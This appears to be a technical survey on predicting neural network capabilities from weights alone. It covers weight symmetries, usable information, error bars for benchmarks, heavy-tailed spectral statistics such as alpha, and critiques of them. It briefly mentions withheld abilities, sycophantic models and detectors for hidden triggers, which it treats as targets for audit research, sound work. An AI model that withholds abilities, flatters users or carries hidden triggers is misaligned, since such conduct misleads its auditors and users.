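# Predicting what a model can do from its weights alone

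## What it means to estimate a capability from weights

A trained neural network consists of its weights, which are a long list of numbers, and its architecture, which is the fixed plan for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Estimating a capability from weights means working out what the network can do by analysing the weights, without running the network on tasks and marking its answers. One reason to do this is that there are too many models to test them all. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) puts the number on the public repository Hugging Face at over a million, most of them undocumented. Another reason is that tests can miss some behaviour. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that this can happen with any method that depends on a chosen set of inputs, when only a rare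 combination of input features sets off the behaviour.

Some researchers estimate a model's capabilities by computing simple statistics of its weights. Others train a second network to read the weights, give the weights to a general language model, or work out the mechanism inside the original model and derive an estimate or a proof from it. Most people who need to know what a model can do run it instead.

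### A network with nine weights

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines a network as a graph arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training sets the biases too, so this report counts them as weights.

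Take two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Hidden unit A adds the inputs. Hidden unit B adds them and subtracts 1. Both apply ReLU, and the output is A's value minus twice B's. Written out unit by unit, with each bias last, the weights are

1, 1, 0 (unit A); 1, 1, −1 (unit B); 1, −2, 0 (output).

A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. On the input (1, 0), A gives 1 and B gives 0, so the output is 1. On (1, 1), A gives 2 and B gives 1, so the output is 0. The input (0, 1) gives 1, and (0, 0) gives 0. The network therefore outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. This is a simple capability, and a reader can work it out by hand from the nine numbers.

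If we list B before A and move their output weights with them, the list becomes 1, 1, −1; 1, 1, 0; −2, 1, 0. Four of the nine entries have changed, but the output is the same for every input because the order of a sum makes no difference. This is called permutation symmetry, and *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Two units allow two orderings, ten allow 3,628,800, and a layer of 256 allows more than 10^500. Each hidden layer can be reordered separately, so the counts multiply. ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. Doubling A's incoming weights to 2 and 2 and halving its output weight to 0.5 doesn't change the function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes weight space as divided into equivalence classes, each containing many weight settings that compute the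 same function.

So very different lists can describe networks that behave the same way. A small change to a list can also change what the network does. If we leave A and B where they were and swap only their output weights, to −2 and 1, the list holds the same nine numbers, but the input (1, 0) now gives −2 and the network no longer works. Any statistic that ignores position, such as the average or largest weight, is the same for the working network and the broken one.

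### Is the information there?

The basic argument for reading weights has four steps.

1. The architecture and the weights together fix the score that the network assigns to every possible output, for every input.
2. A decoding rule turns those scores into an actual output, such as a line of text.
3. What a model can do, under a stated way of using it, is a matter of which outputs follow from which inputs.
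4. Anyone who holds the architecture, the weights and the decoding rule therefore holds everything about the model on which the answer depends.

The first step is close to a definition, and Atkinson states it in nearly those words. The second needs more care. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the decoding rule picks one, often by a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows that the output is a deterministic function only when the weights, the text in front of the model, the decoding procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment are all held fixed. The numerical environment is troublesome in practice because computers round, and the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it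 works from left to right, and 101 if it adds the small numbers first. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one is picked. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the order of addition in fast hardware routines depends on the shape of the batch, so the same prompt can give different text depending on which other requests share the machine, even at temperature zero, the setting at which the decoder always takes the top-scoring token.

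The fourth step still mostly holds, but the quantity to estimate is usually a success rate, which the weights and the decoding rule determine, apart from rounding error. The third step requires more than it appears to, because prompts and tools change what a model achieves and so must be included in the "stated way of using it".

The real trouble is cost. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take the case of intercepted messages in cipher. By the standard mathematics of information the messages tell an eavesdropper a great deal about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. To an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer they tell almost nothing. Their remedy is to define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer can afford:

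I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error (in log-probability) that any method in V achieves on Y with no evidence, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves after seeing X. Let X be a model's weights and Y its capability. The four-step argument holds if V is unlimited, but if V is restricted to, say, linear formulas over the weights, the usable information may be close to zero. In this framework, unlike the standard one, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly considers an observer with limited running time, and what counts as structure rather than noise depends on that limit.

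Sälzer and Lange proved that deciding whether any permitted input makes a network give a specified kind of output is NP-complete, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. No known method solves every instance of such a problem in manageable time as the instances grow. The small network above shows where the difficulty comes from. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once an analyst knows which units are on, only simple linear algebra remains. Two units therefore give four cases to check, and 256 units give 2^256. The result concerns exact answers in the worst case, and trained networks may well be easier to analyze. But it bears directly on claims that a capability is wholly absent, because such a claim means that no input brings the capability out.

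Running a model is itself a computation on its weights, so a benchmark score is a function of the weights, computed through several thousand forward passes. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, those passes are the decryption, because they turn numbers nobody can interpret into answers that can be graded. The dispute is therefore about which computation on the weights gives the best estimate for the compute it uses. From here on, a "weights-only estimate" means one that needs no forward pass of the whole model.

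Running a network on samples is not always the most efficient way to estimate its average output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average without samples, by tracking the approximate distribution of values at each layer. For networks of fixed depth, and when the required error is small enough, sampling takes more computing time than this method by a factor proportional to the network's width. However, the networks had random, untrained weights, and the inputs followed a bell curve, which can be written as a formula in a way that "questions a programmer might ask" cannot.

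Running the model also leaves a gap, because a finite set of tests fixes the function only at the inputs tested. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the activation function is analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and the network has q weights, almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to distinguish any two functions the architecture can express. That is 19 inputs for nine weights and about 14 billion for 7 billion weights. No finite number is enough for ReLU networks, because a narrow spike built from three hidden units can fit between any two neighbouring test points and be zero at every point tested. Enough random inputs still determine a ReLU network's function to within a small average error over the distribution they came from, but this guarantees little about rare inputs.

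### Accuracy, quality, capability, disposition

People who say they predict "what a model can do" from its weights may be predicting any of four things.

The narrowest thing to estimate is accuracy on one test set, a single number that depends on the questions, prompt format and marking scheme. General quality is vaguer. It means how good the model is overall compared with others, and researchers usually measure it by the model's average score over many tests or its error on held-out data. A method can estimate general quality well by detecting how long a model trained, without predicting whether the model can do long division.

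*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two ways to define a specific capability. The first is based on performance over a domain. A model f has capability g over a set of inputs A if f and g roughly agree on A. The nine-weight network has the capability "exactly one is on" over inputs of 0 and 1, but not outside that domain, since it gives 0 on (2, 0). The second definition is based on internal computation. A model has a capability for addition if some circuit in it can add, whether or not the circuit is ever active. Under this definition, someone reading the weights might find an ability that ordinary use never brings out, which is part of the reason to read weights for abilities that a model withholds.

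*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability from the last target, disposition, which it calls propensity. It treats a capability as a hidden quantity of which more is always better. In the standard formula from educational testing, the chance of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance rises as θ passes b, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Too much or too little of a disposition can do harm, so the paper gives each item a lower and an upper limit and multiplies two such curves, which makes success most likely between the limits.

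Their example is a system that prefers red and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will make it fail. The system can count perfectly well in both cases. In their experiments, capability and disposition together predicted success better than either did alone, so a low test score need not mean that a system lacks the ability.

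Sycophancy, or flattery, is the disposition discussed most often below, and slight evidence suggests it may be harder to read off weights than some other properties. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an MIT study that gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, the raw weights of small networks. Astra correctly named the language that each of three tiny language models had trained on (Python, romanised Japanese or English) from their middle layers in all six attempts. It failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic version of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, from the weights alone. It was right on three pairs out of three once it had a tool for looking at attention, the part of the model that moves information between words. Four attempts are very few, and the two tasks differed in model size as well as in the property sought.

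### Levels of access

The word "probe" causes confusion in this literature, because papers on learning from weights often run the model. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) learn a set of artificial inputs, or probes, pass them through the whole network, and train a predictor on the outputs. Their method doesn't use the weights directly, and the symmetries described earlier don't affect it, since reordering hidden units leaves the outputs unchanged. Sarangi and colleagues do the same but also record the values at every hidden layer. For a simple layered network with a suitable smooth activation, they then need only slightly more inputs than the width of the widest layer to recover nearly any set of weights. When they used only outputs, their bound on the number of inputs grew with the total number of weights.

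Horwitz and colleagues multiply the weight matrix of one layer by a set of learned vectors and train a small network on the products. They prove that, with enough vectors, the linear version of this method can express exactly what a linear formula over the whole matrix can, so it is an efficient way to read the matrix. The method counts as weights-only here because it does not run the model.

| What the analyst does | Forward pass of the whole model? | Least access that permits it, in auditors' terms |
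|---|---|---|
| Reads the numbers | No | White-box |
| Passes artificial inputs through part of the network | No | White-box |
| Runs the model and watches its internal states | Yes | Grey-box |
| Runs the model and sees outputs only | Yes | Black-box |

The terms in the last column come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the activity of hidden units. White-box access adds everything else: weights, gradients (how the output shifts as each weight shifts) and the freedom to train the model further. An auditor with white-box access can therefore do all four things in the table, so the term "white-box evaluation" does not specify which of them produced a result.

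Outsiders rarely get access to a commercial model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, from AL1 (black-box, with minimal information about the model) to AL3 (white-box, with comprehensive information). It also notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For now, a weights-only method is useful mainly to developers and to anyone studying models whose weights are public.

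Sharpness and the local learning coefficient often appear beside weight statistics, but neither can be computed from weights alone, because both depend on the model's error, which is measured by running the model on data. Sharpness measures how fast that error rises when the weights change slightly. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures how much room there is around the trained weights in which the error stays nearly as low. Both have an advantage over raw statistics because reordering hidden units does not affect them. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) notes that reordering preserves the local geometry of the error surface along with the model's function.

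### Behavioural evaluation and its error

The usual alternative is behavioural evaluation, in which an evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks, scores the outputs and reports an average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, which lets the evaluator estimate how far the score could lie from the model's underlying skill. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that gets 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.05 points and an interval from about 66% to 74%. Halving the width of that interval takes 2,000 questions.

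The formula assumes that questions are independent, but reading tests tend to ask several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets them all wrong. On DROP, one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the formula gives. Comparisons between models can be more precise than the formula suggests. If two models have independent standard errors of 2.05 points each, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points. If they answer the same questions and their scores correlate at 0.5 from question to question, the margin falls to 4 points.

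The plus or minus 4 applies to the underlying skill. Accuracy on those 500 questions has no error from sampling questions, so the only noise comes from the model's random choice of words.

### Scoring a predictor

Anyone who claims to predict a capability from weights has to compare the predictions with measured values across a collection of models, called a model population. Three measures are commonly used for this comparison.

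R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average. Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the predictions are 55, 58, 72 and 75. The squared errors add up to 58 and the squared distances from the average add up to 500, so R² is 0.88. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and worse guesses give negative values.

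R² depends heavily on how widely the models' scores vary. A predictor that is typically off by 2 points has an R² of 0.99 if the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might if some models are half-trained, but 0.56 if the standard deviation is 3. Noise in the measured scores also limits R². If true skill has a standard deviation of 5 points and each model is scored on its own random sample of 500 questions, with a standard error of about 2 points, even a perfect predictor of skill will reach an R² of only about 0.86.

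Rank correlation compares only the order of the predicted and true values. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's true and predicted rank and n is the number of models. Four models in the right order score 1, and swapping the top two lowers the score to 0.8. A predictor can have a perfect rank correlation and a very poor R². If the predictions above had been 30, 40, 50 and 60, every model would have been ranked correctly, but R² would have been −2.2. Such predictions are good enough for choosing the best of several models, but not for deciding whether one of them has passed a threshold.

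AUROC measures how well a detector predicts a yes-or-no property, such as whether a model carries a hidden trigger. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how rare the property is. A detector that catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would have a high AUROC, but among a thousand models of which only one is bad, it would wrongly flag about a hundred.

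## The view that simple statistics of the weights are enough

Training leaves patterns in a network's weights, and well-trained networks tend to have similar patterns. People who hold this view argue that a few summary numbers are therefore enough to judge a trained model. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) argue in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* that this would be useful in practice, because a company that uses someone else's model often has neither the training data nor a suitable test set. For a chatbot, or a tool that sorts customers into groups, it may not even be obvious what a good test would be. The company does have the weights, and summary numbers take little computation.

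Supporters of the view apply it only to networks that ordinary training produces. Swapping two weights broke the nine-weight network without changing its average or largest weight, but ordinary training doesn't produce networks like that. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) accept that a metric computed without data can't track test error for every model, but they expect it to work within certain classes of models, such as successive stages of one training run.

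### Counting the weights

The simplest statistic is the number of weights, which roughly limits how much a model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that a language model can hold about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates the capacity for memorised training data at about 3.6 bits per weight.

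For a model with one billion weights, the first estimate gives a capacity of 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, and the second gives 450 megabytes. A random ten-digit phone number carries 33.2 bits, so the model could recall about 60 million of them on the first estimate and 108 million on the second. The weight count alone is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim that such a model has memorised 200 million random phone numbers. But both estimates come from measurements on particular models, and a different way of training might change them. The only hard limit is the space the weights take up, which is 2 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each.

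The number of weights limits how many facts a model can store, but it doesn't show what skills the model has. A network has as many weights before training, when it can do nothing useful, as it has afterwards. Many skills also take little storage. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, far more than any model can hold, but the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. We can't tell from the storage limit whether a billion-weight model has learned those instructions.

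Size is still a fair guide when models are otherwise alike, because larger models in a family usually do better than smaller ones. The number of weights is therefore a baseline that any more sophisticated statistic should beat.

### The 120,000 small networks

The best-known result for this view comes from *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020). They trained about 120,000 small image classifiers and tried to predict each one's accuracy from its weights. Han and colleagues count this paper among the early works that treated trained weights as a kind of data.

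Every network had the same 4,970-weight design, with three convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and a final layer that picks one of ten classes. The researchers trained about 30,000 networks on each of four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). They drew the training settings at random, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the activation function and the share of the data used. They never repeated a combination of settings, because having near-copies of a network in both the fitting and test sets would have made the task too easy.

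The researchers fitted predictors on half of each collection and tested them on the other half. For each layer, they computed seven statistics of the weights (mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and the two quartiles) and the same seven for the biases, which gave 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers for the four layers. The best predictor was a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its R² on unseen networks was as follows:

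| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 7 statistics of the whole list | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, no weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

Predictors given the 56 statistics did better than predictors given all 4,970 weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons. A predictor needs fewer examples to learn from fewer inputs, and percentiles require sorting, which their predictors probably could not learn to do. But the relationship between the statistics and accuracy isn't simple, since an essentially linear formula with the same 56 inputs reached only 0.73 on CIFAR-10.

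An R² of 0.98 was easier to reach with these models because many of the CIFAR-10 networks had learned nothing. They scored about 10%, the same as guessing, while the best network scored 56%. Among the networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, two popular optimisers, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others. Biases started at zero in these networks, so small values suggest that training had barely changed the final layer. Detecting failed networks is useful, but it is much easier than telling a 50% network from a 54% one. Predicting accuracy from the training settings alone gave an R² of 0.92 to 0.94.

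The researchers then applied each predictor, without adjusting it, to networks trained on the other image collections. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of network pairs that the predictor ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. Tau was between 0.85 and 0.93 on unseen networks from the predictor's own collection and between 0.60 and 0.80 on other collections, so even in the worst case the predictor ranked about 80% of pairs correctly. The predicted accuracies were less reliable than the rankings, because most MNIST networks score above 60% and no CIFAR-10 network does.

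A harder test used 216 much larger networks, Wide-ResNets trained on colour CIFAR-10. The best reached 93% accuracy. Because Wide-ResNets have a different number of layers from the smaller networks, the researchers used only the 14 statistics of the final layer. Tau with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three widths of Wide-ResNet, so the predictor ordered between 64% and 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Training accuracy predicted test accuracy better, with tau between 0.64 and 0.83.

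Unterthiner and colleagues hoped mainly to learn how training works. They did not offer their method as a replacement for testing, and they expected that running each network on some held-out images would be "a very strong baseline".

### Reading a tail exponent

Unterthiner and colleagues had to fit their predictor to thousands of networks whose accuracy they already knew. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a statistic that needs no such fitting, because their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation implies which values are good.

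The theory starts from an untrained layer, whose weights are random. A layer's eigenvalues here measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and for a large random matrix they fall within a predictable band. As training builds correlations into the layer, some eigenvalues grow far beyond the band, giving their histogram a long tail. Martin and Mahoney described six stages of this process in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), from random-like layers to heavy-tailed ones and finally to collapse. By reducing a small network's batch size, the number of examples it trains on between updates, from 500 to 2, they also moved the eigenvalues of its main layers from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy rose.

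The tail exponent, alpha, measures how quickly the tail thins out. WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, computes it in five steps.

1. Take a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows and M columns (N being the larger number), and form the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N. Each entry of X records how closely two columns of weights resemble each other.
2. Compute the M eigenvalues of X.
3. Choose a value λ_min at which the tail begins, and fit a power law to the eigenvalues above it. In a power law, the density of eigenvalues at size λ is proportional to λ^(−α).
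4. Read off alpha. A heavier tail gives a smaller alpha.
5. Repeat for every layer and average the results.

The usual estimate in step 3 is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. Suppose there are five of them, 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, and the tail begins at 1. Their logarithms are 0, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.79. Alpha is therefore 1 + 5/4.79, or about 2.04.

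Five eigenvalues are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, which is 0.47 here. If the largest eigenvalue were 20 instead of 10, alpha would fall to 1.91. If the tail began at 1.5, alpha would rise to 2.26. WeightWatcher starts the tail at the point that makes the fitted curve match the data most closely. Real layers have more eigenvalues. The matrices in OpenAI's original GPT model have 768 each, and a tail of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 0.1.

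Supporters regard alpha values a little above 2 as ideal. Below 2, they suspect that the layer has overfitted, or memorised its training data at the expense of new cases. There is less agreement about the upper limit. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats layers with an alpha above 4 as under-trained, while Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, give the accepted range as 2 to 6. Yang and colleagues found that when alpha is above 4, often no part of the histogram looks like a power law, and they advise against relying on alpha in such cases.

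Norms are simpler. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue, so in the example they are 18.5 and 10. Doubling every weight in a layer quadruples both values but doesn't change alpha, so Yang and colleagues call the norms scale metrics and alpha a shape metric. Martin and colleagues also use a hybrid called weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue and averages the results across layers.

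### Results on public models

Martin and colleagues calculated these statistics for hundreds of public models and compared them with accuracies that others had reported. Their most detailed tests used four series of image classifiers. For each statistic, they fitted a straight line relating it to accuracy across the models in a series and calculated R².

| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
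|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These values are high, but they measure how well each line fits the models used to draw it. With only four DenseNets, almost any steady trend would give a high R². The ResNet-1K series, with 19 models, provides the most evidence. Weighted alpha did best on that series, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

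Weighted alpha and the norms ranked two language models, GPT and its successor GPT2-small, in the wrong order. The models have the same architecture and number of layers, but GPT was trained on a poorer dataset. Lower values of weighted alpha are supposed to be better, yet it was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small. Plain alpha ranked the models correctly. Many layers of GPT had very large exponents, while no layer of GPT2-small had an exponent above 6.

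Martin and colleagues explain that poorly trained models often have some layers with unusually small norms, which pull weighted alpha down. They call this scale collapse. The explanation is plausible, but they also say that weighted alpha is better for ranking good models within a series, while plain alpha is better for telling good models from bad ones. Someone who knows nothing about two models must therefore decide which statistic to trust when the two statistics rank them differently. Martin and colleagues also urge caution in comparing very different architectures, since a difference in alpha may only reflect the model family.

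Yang and colleagues ran a larger test on language. They trained 360 German-to-English translation models, varying the learning rate, width, depth and number of training examples, which ranged from 160,000 to 2.56 million. They compared 28 statistics, some of which need data, with each model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality.

Over the course of training, shape metrics tended to follow translation quality, while scale metrics tended to follow the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance on training data and on test data. This gap can be misleading. A model with 10% training error and 20% test error has a gap of 10 points, while a model with 30% and 32% has a gap of 2. A metric that ranked models perfectly by gap would rank the second model higher, although it makes many more mistakes.

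The results also depended on how well the researchers had tuned the models. Among models with the best settings for their amount of data, those with smaller exponents translated better. Among badly tuned models, the pattern could reverse, and when the researchers added models with very high learning rates, the overall trend was the opposite of the trend within each group. Martin and Mahoney had reported a similar reversal in their post-mortem of a machine-learning contest. Yang and colleagues respond that the theory is meant for state-of-the-art models, but that restriction is hard to reconcile with the claim that alpha can identify poorly trained ones.

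Their last test used 51 public language models, including members of the BERT, GPT2 and T5 families. Shape metrics again did better than scale metrics overall, but Yang and colleagues concede that none had a particularly strong rank correlation with quality. In a grid of 24 small BERT models, one shape metric correctly ranked wider models higher but also ranked shallower ones higher, even though they perform worse. Yang and colleagues also assumed that larger and deeper models within a family are better, so counting weights would have produced nearly the same ranking.

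### Two theories and a test on larger models

Martin and Mahoney based their original theory largely on observed patterns, and later work has tried to derive them. *SETOL* (semi-empirical theory of learning, 2025) adapts a classic problem from statistical physics, which is to calculate how closely a student network comes to agree with the teacher network that labelled its training examples. *SETOL* treats one layer at a time and uses the actual trained layer as the teacher. Using an approximation suited to very noisy learning, it derives a formula for the layer's quality in terms of quantities from random matrix theory, and it connects this formula to alpha and weighted alpha. If the approximations hold, the theory explains why alpha might measure a layer's quality. Predicting a whole model's test score requires a further assumption about how layers combine.

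Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start from Bayesian statistics. They treat everything before the final layer as a set of features and ask how probable the training answers are, given those features, on average over possible final layers. Minus the logarithm of this probability is called the free energy, and lower is better. Under their assumptions, they can compare the free energies of models trained on the same data by using only the eigenvalues of the final layer. With the best setting of one adjustable parameter, the result is a constant plus

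½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues).

For the five eigenvalues used above, the arithmetic mean is 3.7 and the geometric mean is 2.6, so this term is 0.18. It would be zero if all the eigenvalues were equal. So a heavier tail isn't always better on this account, and Wilson and colleagues derive a best level of heaviness.

Their tests include some of the largest models anyone has applied these methods to. Across a large set of image classifiers, the Spearman correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71. For six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, the correlation with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was −0.66. For six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion weights, the correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, was −0.77.

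With only six models, a random ordering would match or beat the Pythia result about 9% of the time and the Qwen result about 5%. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, so the number of weights is again the baseline to beat, and it may well rank them better. The derivation gives these comparisons only limited support. It assumes that the final layer reproduces the training answers exactly, which large language models generally don't do. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that the version they used for language models doesn't directly allow comparisons between models of different widths. They found no correlation for vision transformers, or for models that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the final layer.

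They report much stronger correlations within single training runs. As Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B trained, free energy correlated with test error at 0.986 and 0.965. But they set the adjustable parameter using the weights from the point in training where test error was lowest, which can't be identified without test results. Two quantities that both change steadily during training will also correlate strongly, whether or not one is a good measure of the other.

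None of these studies involved predicting a particular skill, such as long division. A single quality score per model couldn't do so, because it ranks any two models in the same order for every task. If one model is better at arithmetic and the other at French, that ranking must be wrong for one of those tasks. Statistical detectors of planted behaviour are more specific, but they detect tampering rather than skill.

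### Changing alpha without changing the network

A statistic that measures a network's quality should stay about the same when the weights change but the network's behaviour doesn't. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether alpha and related statistics meet this condition. They note that researchers have already used such statistics to decide which layers to prune, how fast each layer should learn and when to stop training, so a failure would have practical consequences.

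Mason-Williams and colleagues begin with norms. Because of the scaling symmetry of ReLU networks, multiplying the first layer of a two-layer network without biases by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the network's output unchanged, so either layer's norm can be made as large or as small as one likes. They add that averaging over the layers doesn't help. This is not quite right for the norms that Martin and colleagues use. Martin and colleagues average logarithms, so the amount that b adds to one layer's logarithm cancels the amount it takes from the other's. In weighted alpha, the two amounts cancel only if both layers have the same exponent.

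Alpha passes this test because it depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, but it fails if only one hidden unit is rescaled. Suppose a layer has two units, each with its own eigenvalue of 1. Tripling one unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes the eigenvalues to 9 and 1, but the network still computes the same function. A supporter can fairly answer that training doesn't produce such lopsided layers.

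Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, reaching 96.8% accuracy on average. The average alpha of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts. Next they reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 points, but often raised the layer's alpha far above 6. When they filled a layer with fresh random numbers instead, accuracy fell by about 87 points, to the level of guessing. The alphas in the two cases looked much the same, so a layer's alpha did not indicate whether the network had lost about two points of accuracy or 87.

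They repeated the experiment with random replacements in GPT2 and GPT2-Large, language models with 127 million and 774 million weights. The correlation between the replaced layer's alpha and the model's accuracy was −0.04 in the smaller model and −0.13 in the larger. Replacing a single layer often made little difference to performance, whatever the new layer's alpha.

Supporters can fairly reply that the replaced layers were untrained and that their high alphas correctly showed it. Replacing one layer out of dozens also has little effect on the average alpha, which users compare between models. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine alpha as a sign of whether an individual layer has trained. It does count against using a layer's alpha to predict how well the whole model works, since a model can do well with an untrained layer in it.

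Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested the average alpha. Any matrix can be broken down into a rotation, a stretch and a second rotation, and the eigenvalues depend only on the stretch. They fixed the stretch of every layer so that alpha stayed at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and trained only the rotations. All three groups reached similar accuracy on MNIST, and even the group with the highest alphas scored 90.2%, so a network can perform fairly well without an alpha between 2 and 6. But all three groups did worse than the ordinary networks, which Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute to the fixed stretch. MNIST is also an easy task, and the best networks on hard tasks may still need a particular kind of tail.

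Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the alphas that networks had before training. Networks that started with an average alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn. Those that started above 6 learned, and their alphas fell towards the usual range, though some performed well without reaching it. They accept that this fits Martin and Mahoney's idea that training itself produces heavy tails. But networks that started with higher alphas also tended to finish with higher ones, and the standard random starting weights led to final values between 2 and 6. Good models may share this range partly because their developers start from similar random weights.

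## The view that networks can be trained to read weights

A researcher who computes alpha or a norm must decide in advance what to measure. In weight-space learning, this is determined by training instead. A researcher collects many trained networks with a known property and trains a second network, the reader, to predict that property from the weights. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) writes such a collection as pairs (θᵢ, aᵢ), where θᵢ holds the weights of network i and aᵢ is its property, such as its accuracy or the data it trained on. The procedure is the same as training a network to recognise dogs in photographs, except that each example is a network.

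Supporters argue that networks that learn the same thing in similar ways probably have similar patterns in their weights. Given enough examples, another network can be trained to recognize which patterns go with which properties, even when nobody can describe the patterns. It can also use the position of each weight, which is lost in averages and percentiles.

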